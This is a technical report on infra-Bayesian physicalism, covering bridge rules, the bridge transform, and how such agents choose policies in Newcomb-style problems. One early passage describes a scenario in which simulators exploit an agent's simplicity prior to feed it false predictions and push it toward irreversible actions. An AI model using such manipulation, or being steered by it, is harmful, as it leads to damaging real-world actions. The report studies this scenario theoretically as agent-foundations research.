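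Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the complete table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they acknowledge that it had nothing left to learn. It also didn't need Nirvana, because its model already specified how the prediction depended on its policy, so it could find the best policy by an ordinary calculation of expected reward. An evidential agent with the same information would value one box at 10α and both at 11 − 10α, and would switch at the same accuracy of 0.55. The experiment therefore shows that the program can evaluate policies correctly when it has the right law, but it doesn't show whether an infra-Bayesian agent could discover from experience that something is predicting it.

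## How the physicalist framework decides which computations the universe runs

The laws in the previous section connect an agent's policy to what it would observe, but they still describe a Cartesian agent, because the rest of the world appears in them only as a source of observations. Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021 to remove this restriction. A physicalist agent's hypotheses describe the universe from no particular point of view, and the agent then works out where in that universe its own program runs.

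### Bridge rules and the towel over the camera

Physical theories describe entities such as particles and fields, but a robot's evidence consists of data such as pixel values. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its pixels, so they must combine the laws of physics with a bridge rule that translates physical quantities into observations. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* traces the difficulty to the leading models of induction, which don't let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world.

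A bridge rule has to pick out one camera in the whole universe and specify how to read it. Kosoy and Appel think describing this probably takes more information than describing the laws of physics. This matters because these agents favour simple hypotheses. Typically, each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its starting probability.

Suppose someone throws a towel over the robot's camera and every pixel goes black. The robot might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until all its pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles. This exception is easy to describe in terms of pixels. If it adds 10 bits, the hypothesis starts out about a thousandth as probable as ordinary physics, and nothing the robot sees before the towel lands can change that ratio. Describing the exception in terms of particles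 is extremely complicated, because the description has to single out one camera from everything else that exists. If that took 10,000 bits, the ratio would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

In a second interview with Filan, in 2022, Kosoy gave two more reasons to avoid bridge rules. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it gains no evidence for evolution from the fact that evolution explains its existence. It is also open to manipulation, in a scenario Kosoy credits to AI researcher Paul Christiano. Intelligent beings in a universe with simple laws simulate the agent and write what it sees somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. The hypothesis that the agent is in their simulation then has a much shorter bridge rule than the true hypothesis. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, the agent considers it 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. The simulators can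 then feed the agent false predictions that lead it to do something irreversible in the real world. Kosoy and Appel think that a physicalist agent could still face such attacks, but that without a bridge rule it would no longer consider the attackers' hypothesis overwhelmingly likely.

An ideal predictor can learn a thousand-bit bridge rule after roughly a thousand bits' worth of mistakes, which is not many for a robot with a camera. One could therefore object that bridge rules do little harm. Kosoy and Appel reply that agents often learn much more slowly than such a predictor. An agent rewarded only for entering the right *n*-bit password may need around 2ⁿ attempts. Rare mistakes can also be very harmful, as the simulation scenario shows.

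### Computations, physical states and a joint belief

A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rule. Its ingredients are as follows:

- **Γ, the set of computational universes.** Take a finite set of programs *R* and a finite set of possible outputs Σ. A computational universe *y* assigns an output to every program, so Γ = Σᴿ. In one computational universe 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42.
- **Φ, the set of physical states.** Each state *x* is a complete history of the physical world. Different hypotheses can use different sets, so one might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields.
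- **Θ, a joint belief about both.** This is an ultradistribution over pairs (*y*, *x*), that is, a convex set of measures on those pairs, which the agent uses to find its largest expected loss.

Only one computational universe is correct, but an agent with limited computing power can't tell which. Some programs never halt, so they have no output. Kosoy told Filan that the theory can assign them outputs anyway, because the agent will never see evidence against those outputs.

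The joint belief connects computations to physics. If someone runs a program on a working computer, the agent may be unsure of both the program's output and the number that will appear on the screen, but it believes the two will match.

A physical state may leave several computational universes open, and α denotes the set of them. A computation is realised when all the members of α agree on its output. For example, if the state includes a working calculator that shows 63 for 7 × 9, every member of α gives 63 as the answer, so that computation is realised. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) points out that 7 × 9 would also be realised if someone worked it out in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. "Running" a program therefore has a broader meaning here than usual, since anything in the world that depends on the output is enough.

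Physics can also determine how the outputs of programs are related without determining any single output. Take two programs that each output 0 or 1, and write 01 for the computational universe in which the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. If α is {00, 01}, the first program is realised and the second is not. If α is {00, 11}, neither is realised, but the physical state depends on whether their outputs match.

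### The bridge transform

The agent's hypothesis is about pairs (*y*, *x*) and doesn't mention α. The bridge transform adds it, turning the joint belief Θ into a belief Br(Θ) about triples (*y*, α, *x*). A measure θ on these triples belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which *y* is a member of α.
2. Take any function *s* from Γ to Γ. Replace each *y* with *s*(*y*), delete the weight wherever *s*(*y*) is not in α, and then drop α. The result must be one of the measures in Θ.

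In symbols, where el Γ is the set of pairs (*y*, α) such that *y* is in α, the conditions are:

supp θ ⊆ el Γ × Φ

pr χ (*s* × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every *s*: Γ → Γ

Here supp θ is the set of triples that have weight under θ. The operation (*s* × id)∗ replaces *y* with *s*(*y*), χ deletes the triples that have become inconsistent, and pr drops α.

Under the first condition, physics cannot rule out the correct computational universe. Under the second, the agent can change the outputs of computations freely, as long as it preserves everything the physical state records about them. If a state leaves both 63 and 42 open as answers to 7 × 9, the agent can replace either answer with the other without changing the state, and its hypothesis will still allow the result. If the hypothesis rules out the result, the state did not leave both answers open.

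### One program with two outputs

Suppose there is a single program, which outputs 0 or 1, and two physical states, A and B. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output but knows how likely each state would be given each output.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Overlap (the smaller number) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

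The program is not run when α contains both outputs. To find how probable this can be, let *u* be the weight on "not run, state A" and *v* the weight on "not run, state B". By the second condition, the agent must be able to move all this weight to output 0 and stay within its hypothesis, so *u* can be at most 0.8 and *v* at most 0.2. It must also be able to move all the weight to output 1 instead, so *u* can be at most 0.3 and *v* at most 0.7. The probability that the program is not run is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

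Kosoy and Appel prove that, for any program with two outputs and any agent with this kind of belief, the highest probability that the program is not run is 1 minus the total variation distance between two distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the distributions, which here is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5.

We can picture the physical world in this example as tossing a fair coin. On heads, A occurs with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, whatever the program outputs. On tails, A occurs if the output is 0 and B occurs if it is 1. This gives exactly the probabilities in the table, and the program's output matters only half the time.

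If the two outputs led to the same distribution, the distance would be 0, and the probability that the program is not run could be as high as 1. If output 0 always led to A and output 1 always led to B, the distance would be 1, and the program would certainly be run.

The bridge transform limits only how probable it is that a program is not run. In the main example, the probability that it is run can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and even when both outputs lead to the same distribution, the agent can't rule out that the program is run. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a more detailed description of the same world might reveal something that depends on the output. (A revised transform, published in 2025, does allow an agent to be sure that a program is not running.)

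The agent also has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, then average the results. Suppose one hypothesis is that a light is on exactly when a program outputs 1, and another is that the light is on exactly when the program outputs 0. The universe runs the program under either hypothesis. But if the agent first averaged the hypotheses with equal weight, the light would have a probability of one half of being on whatever the program's output, and the program might appear not to run.

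Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. For example, a more precise hypothesis always gives a result that is at least as precise, and applying the transform again with the set α as the physical state adds no information about which computations run. These properties are some evidence that the definition is natural, but they don't show that no other definition would do as well. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory, says that allowing every function *s* "doesn't feel fully principled". An arbitrary function from Γ to Γ can scramble the outputs of all programs at once, and it is unclear why that is the right way to vary them.

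### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

The calculation above relied on Knightian uncertainty about the output. Suppose instead that the agent gives output 0 a probability of 0.9 and output 1 a probability of 0.1, and that the program makes no difference to the physical state. The agent must be able to move all the weight on "not run" to output 1, but its hypothesis gives that output a total weight of only 0.1. "Not run" can therefore have a weight of at most 0.1, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least 0.9. This is counterintuitive, because nothing in the physical state suggests that the universe runs it.

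An agent that is certain of a program's output must also be certain that the universe runs the program. If a program has a thousand equally likely outputs, the probability that physics is consistent with all of them is at most 0.001. An ideal Bayesian agent, which is certain of every mathematical truth, would conclude that the universe runs every program. In Kosoy's example, the answer to whether the universe is running 2 + 2 is always yes.

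With complete Knightian uncertainty, the agent's belief includes a distribution on which the output is certainly 0 and another on which it is certainly 1, so the agent can move the weight to either output. The theory handles the counterlogical suppositions that are a problem for FDT in the same way. To suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the measures in its belief that give no weight to any other output. This involves no contradiction, because its belief had left the output open. The method works only while the output is open, so an agent that had already worked out its own choice could not use it to consider a different one.

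### How an agent finds itself

The agent's own program, G, is one of the programs in *R*. G takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. A program can obtain its own source code by a standard technique called quining, so the agent can look for G in any universe it considers.

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy describes an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares how the physical world would be if G responded to a red room by raising its left hand with how it would be if G raised its right. If the world would differ, then under the hypothesis the universe runs G on the input "red room", so someone with the agent's program sees a red room. If the world would be the same, the hypothesis gives the agent no reason to expect to see one.

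The agent can therefore test a description of the whole universe against its own observations without a bridge rule. It can more or less ignore a universe that never runs G, since its choices would make no difference there. Hypotheses that make the agent's existence more probable have more influence on what it does, so a theory such as evolution can gain support by explaining why the agent exists.

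The towel example is no longer much of a problem either. A hypothesis that made the fine-structure constant depend on the agent's seeing black would have to specify which program counts as the agent. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this would add about as many bits as G's source code contains, so the protection is weaker for an agent with a very short program.

Kosoy and Appel also considered whether a Cartesian agent could learn to reason like this by itself. It would need a hypothesis that contained its own source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code to include. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a computer might learn to do this if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program.

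### Matching programs to physical things

The bridge transform avoids MacAskill's worry that the US economy might happen to run the agent's algorithm, G, because it doesn't rely on matching physical states to computational ones. If the agent believes the economy would be the same whatever G returned, the economy is not running G, however one labels its parts. If a predictor simulates G and fills a box based on the result, the contents of the box depend on G's output, so her simulation counts as running G.

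The transform may also help answer an argument about consciousness in *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*. "SI" is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that favours short programs. According to the argument, a theory that derives experiences from computations must first decode logic gates, then machine code, then higher-level languages, and each layer makes the theory longer. A theory that identifies experience with something physical, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field, avoids these layers and should be preferred for its simplicity. The essay replies that there may be a simple account of when a physical structure implements a computation, but that finding one is an unsolved technical problem. The bridge transform is a candidate because its definition is short and doesn't refer to layers.

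However, the transform extracts only what is already in the joint belief. The agent still has to believe that the world would be different if G returned a different output, and this belief may be hard to state for a program several layers above the hardware. FDT has a similar gap, since its agent starts with a graph someone else drew. Kosoy answers that a physicalist agent starts with many hypotheses about how computations and physics are connected, favours the simple ones, and uses evidence to narrow them down.

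But, as with FDT's graph, no experiment can vary a program's output on a fixed input. A calculator that shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048 fits both the hypothesis that it displays whatever the sum is and the hypothesis that it would show 7336 even if the sum were different. The agent has to choose between them by simplicity, which is reasonable because a single rule covering every sum is much shorter than a separate entry for each one.

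### Copies

A physicalist agent doesn't consider a universe more likely just because it contains more copies of the agent. If the universe runs the agent's program G on a certain input, then G's output on that input affects the physical state, whether there is one copy or ten. Some theories of anthropic reasoning, which is about what one can infer from one's own existence, instead treat a universe with ten copies as ten times as likely as a universe with one, other things being equal.

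Kosoy argues that the number of copies is not well defined. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies. One could then move them into the same room, replace them with a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or build that computer with thicker wires. No step in this series clearly turns two copies into one.

Extra copies can still matter indirectly if they are unreliable, because they can make the physical state depend more strongly on the program's output. Suppose a physical state contains two independent records of the output, each with the probabilities in the earlier table. The distributions for the two possible outputs then differ by 0.55, instead of 0.5 with one record, so the probability that the program is not run is at most 0.45.

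Copies that observe different things are also distinct. A universe might run G on both "red room" and "green room", and then both observations occur. A hypothesis which implies that G runs on nearly every possible input usually has little influence on the agent's choice, because much the same things happen whatever the agent does.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a hypothesis that assigns each possible measurement its standard quantum probabilities but leaves the correlations between measurements open. Applying the bridge transform gives a form of the many-worlds interpretation, since the universe can run the agent on several different histories. However, histories that standard quantum theory makes very unlikely can go unrealised with a probability close to 1.

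### Is it an objective fact that the universe runs a program?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) asks whether there is a principled difference between a calculator and a rock. Under the physicalist framework, they differ because the calculator's display would be different if the sum were different, while the rock would stay the same. But the bridge transform starts from an agent's beliefs, so two agents might disagree about which things are calculators.

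Kosoy and Appel raise this objection themselves. Suppose an agent's hypothesis includes that a certain large number is prime. The number is then prime in every computational universe the agent considers, so the program that tests it counts as realised in every physical state, even if nobody has ever run it. An agent with the same beliefs about physics that had never considered the number could leave the result open. Whether the universe runs the test would then seem to depend on what the agent believes about the number.

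Their reply is that the agent who knows the answer is also part of the universe. Once it has learned that the number is prime, its memory physically records the fact, so something in the world does depend on the result. Another agent who knows that the first agent is a rational physicalist and will learn this hypothesis has to agree that the fact is realised. They conclude only that realisation may be objective in some sense.

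The reply works for facts that an agent has learned about its own universe. But the agent may also consider a universe that contains neither itself nor anyone else who knows that the number is prime. Nothing in that universe records the test's result, yet the test still counts as realised under the transform. This may not harm the agent's decisions, since its choices make no difference there, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that realisation is an objective fact about that universe.

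Kosoy hopes to show that physicalist agents would at least agree with one another. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event, even if they have seen different evidence. Cartesian agents don't share a prior, because each one's prior is about its own observations, but physicalist agents could, since their hypotheses are all about the same computations. Kosoy told Filan that a similar theorem might therefore hold for physicalist agents, but presented this as a conjecture.

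## How a physicalist agent evaluates its own policies

The bridge transform gives a physicalist agent a belief about which computations the universe runs, including the agent's own program, G. To choose a policy, the agent uses that belief to work out what would happen under each way G could behave.

### From a belief to a loss

The agent starts with a prior ζ over hypotheses, each of which is a joint belief Θ about computations and physics. It evaluates a policy π as follows:

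1. Apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drop the physical states, and average the results using the prior. This leaves a belief about pairs (*y*, α), where *y* is a computational universe and α is the set of computational universes that the physical world leaves open.
2. Keep only the pairs in which G behaves as π says. Call the set of these pairs C(π).
3. Take the largest expected loss over what remains.

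The agent then follows the policy with the smallest result. Kosoy and Appel write the whole calculation as:

L_pol(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤_C(π))(L)

Here ⊤_C(π) contains every measure that lies wholly inside C(π), and applying a set of measures to the loss L means taking the largest expected value of L over the set. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) calculates this by multiplying each measure by 1 inside C(π) and by 0 outside, which gives the same answer if losses are never negative. This evaluation rule is the one used in disambiguative decision theory, with pairs (*y*, α) in place of outcomes.

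L depends on *y* and α but not on the physical state, because each hypothesis can describe physics in its own terms. The agent's loss is therefore defined in terms of computations. A selfish agent, for example, cares about which inputs the universe runs G on.

### Restricting a belief instead of setting a node

Step 2 works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own program. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem has an ordinary probability for its output and is 99.9% sure that it will take one box. Compared with the best outcome of $1,001,000, taking one box loses $11,000 on average and taking both loses $990,000. Step 2 deletes possibilities without scaling up the probabilities of the rest, so the agent would calculate a loss of 0.999 × $11,000 = $10,989 for one box and 0.001 × $990,000 = $990 for both. It would take both boxes because the low probability it gave that choice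 makes the calculated loss smaller.

If the agent were certain of its output, every other policy would leave no measure and so an expected loss of zero, the best possible result. This is Nirvana again, and Kosoy gives it as a reason the framework cannot use ordinary probabilities.

With complete Knightian uncertainty, the agent's belief includes a measure on which G certainly takes one box and another on which G certainly takes both. Each policy keeps a measure at full weight, so the agent calculates the correct losses, $11,000 for one-boxing and $990,000 for two-boxing. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesian agents generally decide this way, by combining their belief with the supposition "what if I take this action".

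An FDT agent can set the node F to an output that it is sure F doesn't have. The physicalist agent evaluates a policy only by discarding possibilities from its belief, so it has to stay uncertain about its own program's output, even when that output is easy to compute.

Both agents still need to know how the rest of the world varies with their output. An FDT agent gets this information from its graph. In the simplest physicalist hypotheses, the agent gets it from a rule that gives the probabilities of physical states for each output of G. Θ combines this rule with complete uncertainty about G's output.

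### Which histories a policy covers

Kosoy and Appel give two definitions of C(π). Under the one they call naive (Definition 1.4), G must follow π on every possible history. This is how updateless decision theory evaluates a policy.

Under the "fair" one (Definition 1.5), G must do what π says only on histories that meet two conditions:

- At every earlier step of the history, all members of α agree that G takes the action the history records.
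- The history fits some complete course of events in which the agent's computer shows only results that are correct in *y*.

The fair version therefore drops any history that records an action G would not have taken. If G starts by pressing button A, a history that starts with button B doesn't count. The fair version also drops histories in which the universe never runs G on some earlier step. This would happen if someone started a simulation of the agent midway, with ready-made memories of a hundred experiments. Finally, it drops histories in which the computer has shown a wrong answer, such as 7337 for 6288 + 1048.

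These conditions don't require anyone to actually make the latest observation. A policy still covers what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the box is always empty. If a simulator runs G through all hundred experiments from the beginning, feeding it false results, the policy covers every step. Filan asked whether going under general anaesthetic would break the sequence. Kosoy said it would not, because only the order of actions and observations matters, and the sequence continues from where it stopped.

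Kosoy and Appel want the fair version because an agent can't learn unless it trusts its memory. Under the naive version, an agent that remembers a hundred experiments is also choosing for any copy that someone has given false memories of the same experiments. If such copies matter enough, the agent can't act on what the experiments seem to show.

They call the fair definition tentative because they have only one result in its favour. They show that C(π) does not depend on what π does in histories containing an action that π would not have taken. Two policies that differ only in such histories get the same loss.

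This property has a drawback, which one of Kosoy's examples illustrates. An agent presses button A or button B and then faces Newcomb's problem with an opaque box. Omega, a perfect predictor, fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. An updateless agent takes one box in both cases and gets $1,000,000. Suppose a physicalist agent considers pressing A and then taking one box. The fair version doesn't restrict what G would do after pressing B, so in the worst case G would take both boxes there, Omega leaves the box empty, and the agent gets nothing. Pressing A and taking both boxes guarantees $1,000, so the agent does that.

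In another of Kosoy's examples, a light could be green or red but is always red. After seeing the light, the agent presses A or B and then faces the two boxes. Omega fills the opaque box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing A, or after seeing green and pressing B. An updateless agent can plan to take one box after green and both after red, and get $1,001,000. But nothing in this world depends on which button the agent would press after green, so that step is never realised. The fair version therefore ignores everything that would follow it, and the physicalist agent again gets $1,000.

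Kosoy defends the second result by arguing that an agent that remembers seeing an impossible green light should doubt its whole picture of the world. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help with the first example, where both buttons work and the agent could easily have pressed the other one.

### Newcomb's problem with an opaque box

To apply the framework to Newcomb's problem, we need to add a step after the choice, because money in a box makes no difference to a selfish physicalist agent until G runs on an observation of it. So suppose the agent chooses, sees how much it has won, and then takes an unimportant action, such as nodding or not nodding.

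Kosoy and Appel define a selfish agent's loss (Definition 3.1) in terms of the histories it experiences. These are histories that meet the two conditions above, together with a next action on which all members of α agree. The loss is:

L_phys(*y*, α) = the smallest, over all experienced histories, of the largest loss that could follow from that history

A history that breaks off is assigned the loss of its worst possible continuation. If there are several copies of the agent, the copy with the lowest loss determines the overall loss.

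Corollary 4.3 connects this to the agents of earlier sections by showing that a policy's physicalist loss equals its ordinary Cartesian loss under any causal law, meaning one in which the world responds only to the actions the agent has taken so far. Under such a law, the physical state is the agent's complete history. Policies that fit this history can differ elsewhere, so what G does off that history varies across the members of α. Kosoy uses this to prove that the agent experiences only the steps of its actual history.

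Opaque Newcomb is causal in form, so the corollary applies. Kosoy and Appel prove the corollary, but the application to Newcomb's problem is this report's own. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the losses are:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000 (99%) | $1,001,000 (1%) | $11,000 |
| Take both boxes | $0 (1%) | $1,000,000 (99%) | $990,000 |

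The agent takes one box and wins $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for taking both. (The same two figures appear as losses and as winnings because they happen to add up to $1,001,000.)

The definitions give the same result directly. Under Definition 1.5, the policy applies to the first choice, because no earlier step could disqualify it, and then to every sum the agent might see after the choice it made. The agent experiences two histories, the choice alone and the choice followed by the sum it sees. The choice alone counts as a loss of $1,001,000, the loss of its worst continuation. The completed history never has a higher loss than the choice alone, so the completed history determines the agent's loss. If the universe stopped running G as soon as G had chosen, both choices would count as a loss of $1,001,000, and the agent would be indifferent.

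A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy works the same way. Both copies run G on the same history, and each then sees its own winnings. Cooperating loses $1,000 and defecting loses $1,000,000, so the agent cooperates.

Corollary 4.5 extends the theorem to an agent with a computer on which it can run other programs. The bridge transform may then leave open whether the universe runs those programs, but this doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on what the universe records about G. The theorem requires that the other programs have no connection with G. Kosoy and Appel say that if the agent uses the computer to simulate itself, it should expect to experience the simulation.

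### When the predictor's simulation counts

When a predictor simulates a selfish agent, the agent may also incur the simulated copy's loss. Kosoy and Appel warn that the physicalist and Cartesian losses no longer agree for pseudocausal laws, because the copy may face a situation that never arises for the original.

The source of these definitions doesn't work through an example, so the following calculation applies them to the transparent Newcomb problem. The agent walks into a room in every computational universe under consideration. It sees whether the large box is full or empty, makes its choice and then sees its winnings. The predictor has simulated G seeing a full box. If the simulated G left the $1,000 behind, the predictor fills the real box with probability 0.99, and otherwise with probability 0.01.

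The simulation is part of the physical world, so the physical state records what G does on seeing a full box even when the real box is empty. Kosoy's Proposition 4.1 then gives the exact bridge transform. The set α contains every computational universe that fits the physical record.

Under Definition 1.5, a policy specifies what the agent does if it sees a full box and what it does if it sees an empty one, because the only earlier step is walking in. When the agent considers leaving the $1,000, it therefore discards every possibility in which the simulation takes both boxes. The result then depends on how long the simulation runs. The two policies in this table take both boxes if the large one is empty.

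| Policy when the box is full | Expected loss if the simulation stops at the choice | Expected loss if the simulation runs on to the payout |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | $10,990 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $990,000 | $0 |

If the simulation stops at the choice, the simulated history ends there and gets the loss of its worst continuation, $1,001,000. The original never loses more than that, so only the original's winnings matter. The agent leaves the $1,000 and wins $990,010 on average, as an FDT agent does.

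Now suppose the simulation continues until the copy sees its winnings. A copy that takes both boxes sees $1,001,000, a loss of zero. A policy's loss is the loss of its best-off copy, so taking both boxes has zero loss, even though the original usually finds the large box empty. A copy that leaves the $1,000 sees $1,000,000, a loss of $1,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes, and the original wins $11,000 on average instead of $990,010.

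The choice makes sense for this agent because it cares about its program's experience of winning money, which the simulation provides. But it is the wrong choice for an agent that wants money in the real world. The opaque version has the same weakness if the predictor continues her simulation and shows the copy winnings that the original would not see. Corollary 4.3 does not cover such a simulation.

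Kosoy and Appel suggest two repairs. One is to consider only predictors who discontinue their simulations, whose simulated copies of the agent would not be the best-off ones. The other is to give the agent a loss that counts only copies in "baseline reality". They expect that agents with unselfish preferences could avoid the problem, but leave this to later work.

If the simulation stops at the choice, the agent also leaves the $1,000 when the predictor is perfect. The losses are then $1,000 for leaving it and $1,000,000 for taking both boxes, even in a single round. The Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent was indifferent here, but the physicalist agent does better because its policy restricts the simulation directly. Kosoy also concludes that a physicalist agent would take one box in a repeated version, but doesn't say how far the simulation runs. For non-physicalist infra-Bayesian agents, *Formalizing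 Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a sufficient condition for near-optimal choice in such problems. Kosoy and Appel have no comparable theorem for physicalist agents outside the causal case.

### Counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail

The same method settles two other problems in which a perfect predictor simulates the agent. In counterfactual mugging, Omega simulates G's response to tails when the coin lands heads. The expected loss is $5,050 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, the same as for the Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent, so the physicalist agent pays. Continuing the simulation makes no difference, because a simulated copy that has just paid $100 is worse off than the original, which gets $10,000.

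In XOR blackmail, suppose the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor always simulates G reading the letter. If the simulation stops at the choice, the expected loss is $10,990 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, again the same as for the Cartesian agent, so the agent refuses.

The agent instead pays the blackmailer if the simulation goes on to show the copy an outcome that makes the letter true. A copy that pays then learns that it has no termites and has lost only $1,000. Under the policy of paying, some copy always experiences this, so the expected loss is $1,000, even when the original has termites and loses $1,000,000. The policy of refusing still has an expected loss of $10,000.

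### Does a physicalist agent use functional decision theory?

Ogren, who published the revised bridge transform in 2025, states that physicalist agents use functional decision theory (FDT) because causal decision theory would require the framework to define time or causation, which would make it considerably more complicated. That explains why the framework isn't causal, but it doesn't show that the agents' choices match FDT's.

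A physicalist agent does resemble an FDT agent. It evaluates a policy by what follows from its program's output wherever the world depends on that output, and it doesn't condition on what it has seen. It agrees with FDT about opaque Newcomb, the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and counterfactual mugging. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy made the weaker claim that the behaviour of infra-Bayesian agents in general is "more or less equivalent" to FDT in such problems.

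Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy. In the two-button example, that agent would take one box and get $1,000,000, while the physicalist agent gets only $1,000. The naive counterfactual would remove this disagreement, but Kosoy and Appel reject it because it prevents learning. The physicalist agent also considers the worst case within each hypothesis, whereas FDT uses a single expected value.

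The disagreements over transparent Newcomb and XOR blackmail instead come mainly from what a selfish physicalist agent wants. An FDT agent that valued simulated winnings as highly as real ones might make the same choices. Physicalist agents are better described as using a decision theory close to FDT, with a narrower counterfactual and an unusual idea of self-interest.

The table shows how well supported each result is. Results marked "derived here" were obtained in this report by applying Kosoy and Appel's definitions to the problem, and all of them are for a selfish agent using the fair counterfactual.

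| Problem | Physicalist agent's choice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any causal law | Same as the Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent | Proved (Corollary 4.3) |
| Causal law, with a computer running programs unconnected to G | Same as the Cartesian infra-Bayesian agent | Proved (Corollary 4.5) |
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | Take one box | Derived here from Corollary 4.3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Cooperate | Derived here from Corollary 4.3 |
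| Transparent Newcomb, simulation stops at the choice | Leave the $1,000 | Derived here |
| Transparent Newcomb, simulation runs on to the payout | Take both boxes | Derived here |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Derived here |
| XOR blackmail, simulation stops at the choice | Refuse | Derived here |
| XOR blackmail, simulation runs on to the outcome | Pay | Derived here |
| Two buttons, then Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Kosoy's example; figures derived here |
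| Pseudocausal problems, unselfish agent | Depends on the loss function | Unknown in general |
| Predictors who use only rough evidence about the agent | Depends on the joint belief | Unknown in general |

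## Which preferences a physicalist agent can have

Some of the odder choices in the last section came from the rule that the best-off copy of a selfish agent determines the agent's loss. Kosoy and Appel chose that rule partly because their framework excludes most of the alternatives. The framework also excludes many preferences that people have, such as wanting a certain kind of suffering not to occur.

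### Caring about computations

A physicalist agent's loss is defined in terms of computations, so an agent that wants paperclips can't just count them in the physical state. Counting them would require a rule in each hypothesis for translating physical states into paperclips, which would bring back the problems of bridge rules. For example, a hypothesis could say, with little added complexity, that the fine-structure constant doubles once every paperclip is red.

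Kosoy's alternative is to pick a model of physics in which "paperclip" can be defined. The agent then wants the universe to run the computations that simulate this model with lots of paperclips in it. A computer simulation is as good for this purpose as a world of solid paperclips. Kosoy told Filan that the agent also can't distinguish a quantum universe containing a simulated classical one from a classical universe containing a simulated quantum one. Someone who wants their friends to be real rather than simulated cannot express that wish in these terms. (Kosoy has since renamed the framework "formal computational realism".)

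Kosoy and Appel give exact definitions for an agent that wants gliders, which are small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells updated by a fixed rule. They think the same method would work for diamonds or people, but they didn't know how to apply it when the chosen model of physics involves chance.

### Why a computation might always be running

The bridge transform gives the agent a belief about triples (*y*, α, *x*), where α is the set of computational universes compatible with the physical state *x*. When α is smaller, the physical state carries more information about computations, and more computations are realised. Kosoy and Appel show in Proposition 2.4 that the agent's belief also contains every measure obtained by moving weight from α to a smaller set that still includes *y*.

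The second condition in the transform's definition deletes weight wherever the replacement for *y* is outside α and requires the remaining measure to belong to the agent's hypothesis. Shrinking α only deletes more weight. The hypothesis contains every measure smaller than one of its members, so it still contains the remaining measure.

The set α can shrink until it contains only *y*, in which case the universe runs every program. The agent can never rule this out, so it can't be even 1% confident that the universe doesn't run a particular program, although it can be certain that the universe does.

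Kosoy told Filan that quantum fields, for example, might turn out to consist of something finer that encodes large numbers of suffering humans.

### The monotonicity principle

Suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 if the universe runs a certain torture program and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can switch off the only computer known to be running the program. But in the worst case the universe also runs the program somewhere else, so the agent's largest expected loss is 10 either way. If the losses are reversed, the agent wants the program to run. Leaving the computer on then guarantees a loss of 0, while switching it off allows a loss of 10, so the agent leaves it on.

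Proposition 3.1 generalises this. Take any loss L and define

L_max(*y*, α) = the largest value of L(*y*, α′) over all sets α′ that lie within α and contain *y*

Both functions have the same largest expected value over the agent's belief, so we can treat L_max as the agent's loss function. L_max never rises when more computations are realised. Kosoy and Appel therefore require this of every loss function and call the requirement the monotonicity principle.

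The proposition applies to the whole belief, before the agent restricts it to one policy. Under the "fair" counterfactual, a policy covers more histories when more computations are realised, so the restriction can delete some of the smaller sets that the argument needs. Kosoy and Appel don't prove that L and L_max still rank policies the same way when this happens, so their argument for the principle is slightly incomplete.

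In *Could you explain what the monotonicity principle is*, an online exchange with a reader, Kosoy gives the example of a selfish agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so these are its only possible experiences. The universe might run the agent's program on neither input, on one of them, or on both. The principle requires that:

L(neither) ≥ L(red only)

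L(neither) ≥ L(green only)

L(red only) ≥ L(both)

L(green only) ≥ L(both)

Therefore, no outcome can be worse than experiencing neither room or better than experiencing both. The principle does not rank the two rooms against each other. Suppose the agent is tortured in the green room. It could assign a loss of 10 to neither room, 9 to green only, 1 to red only, and 1 to both rooms. If it had to choose one room, it would choose red. But if it was already going to experience the red room, it would not give up anything to avoid also experiencing the green one.

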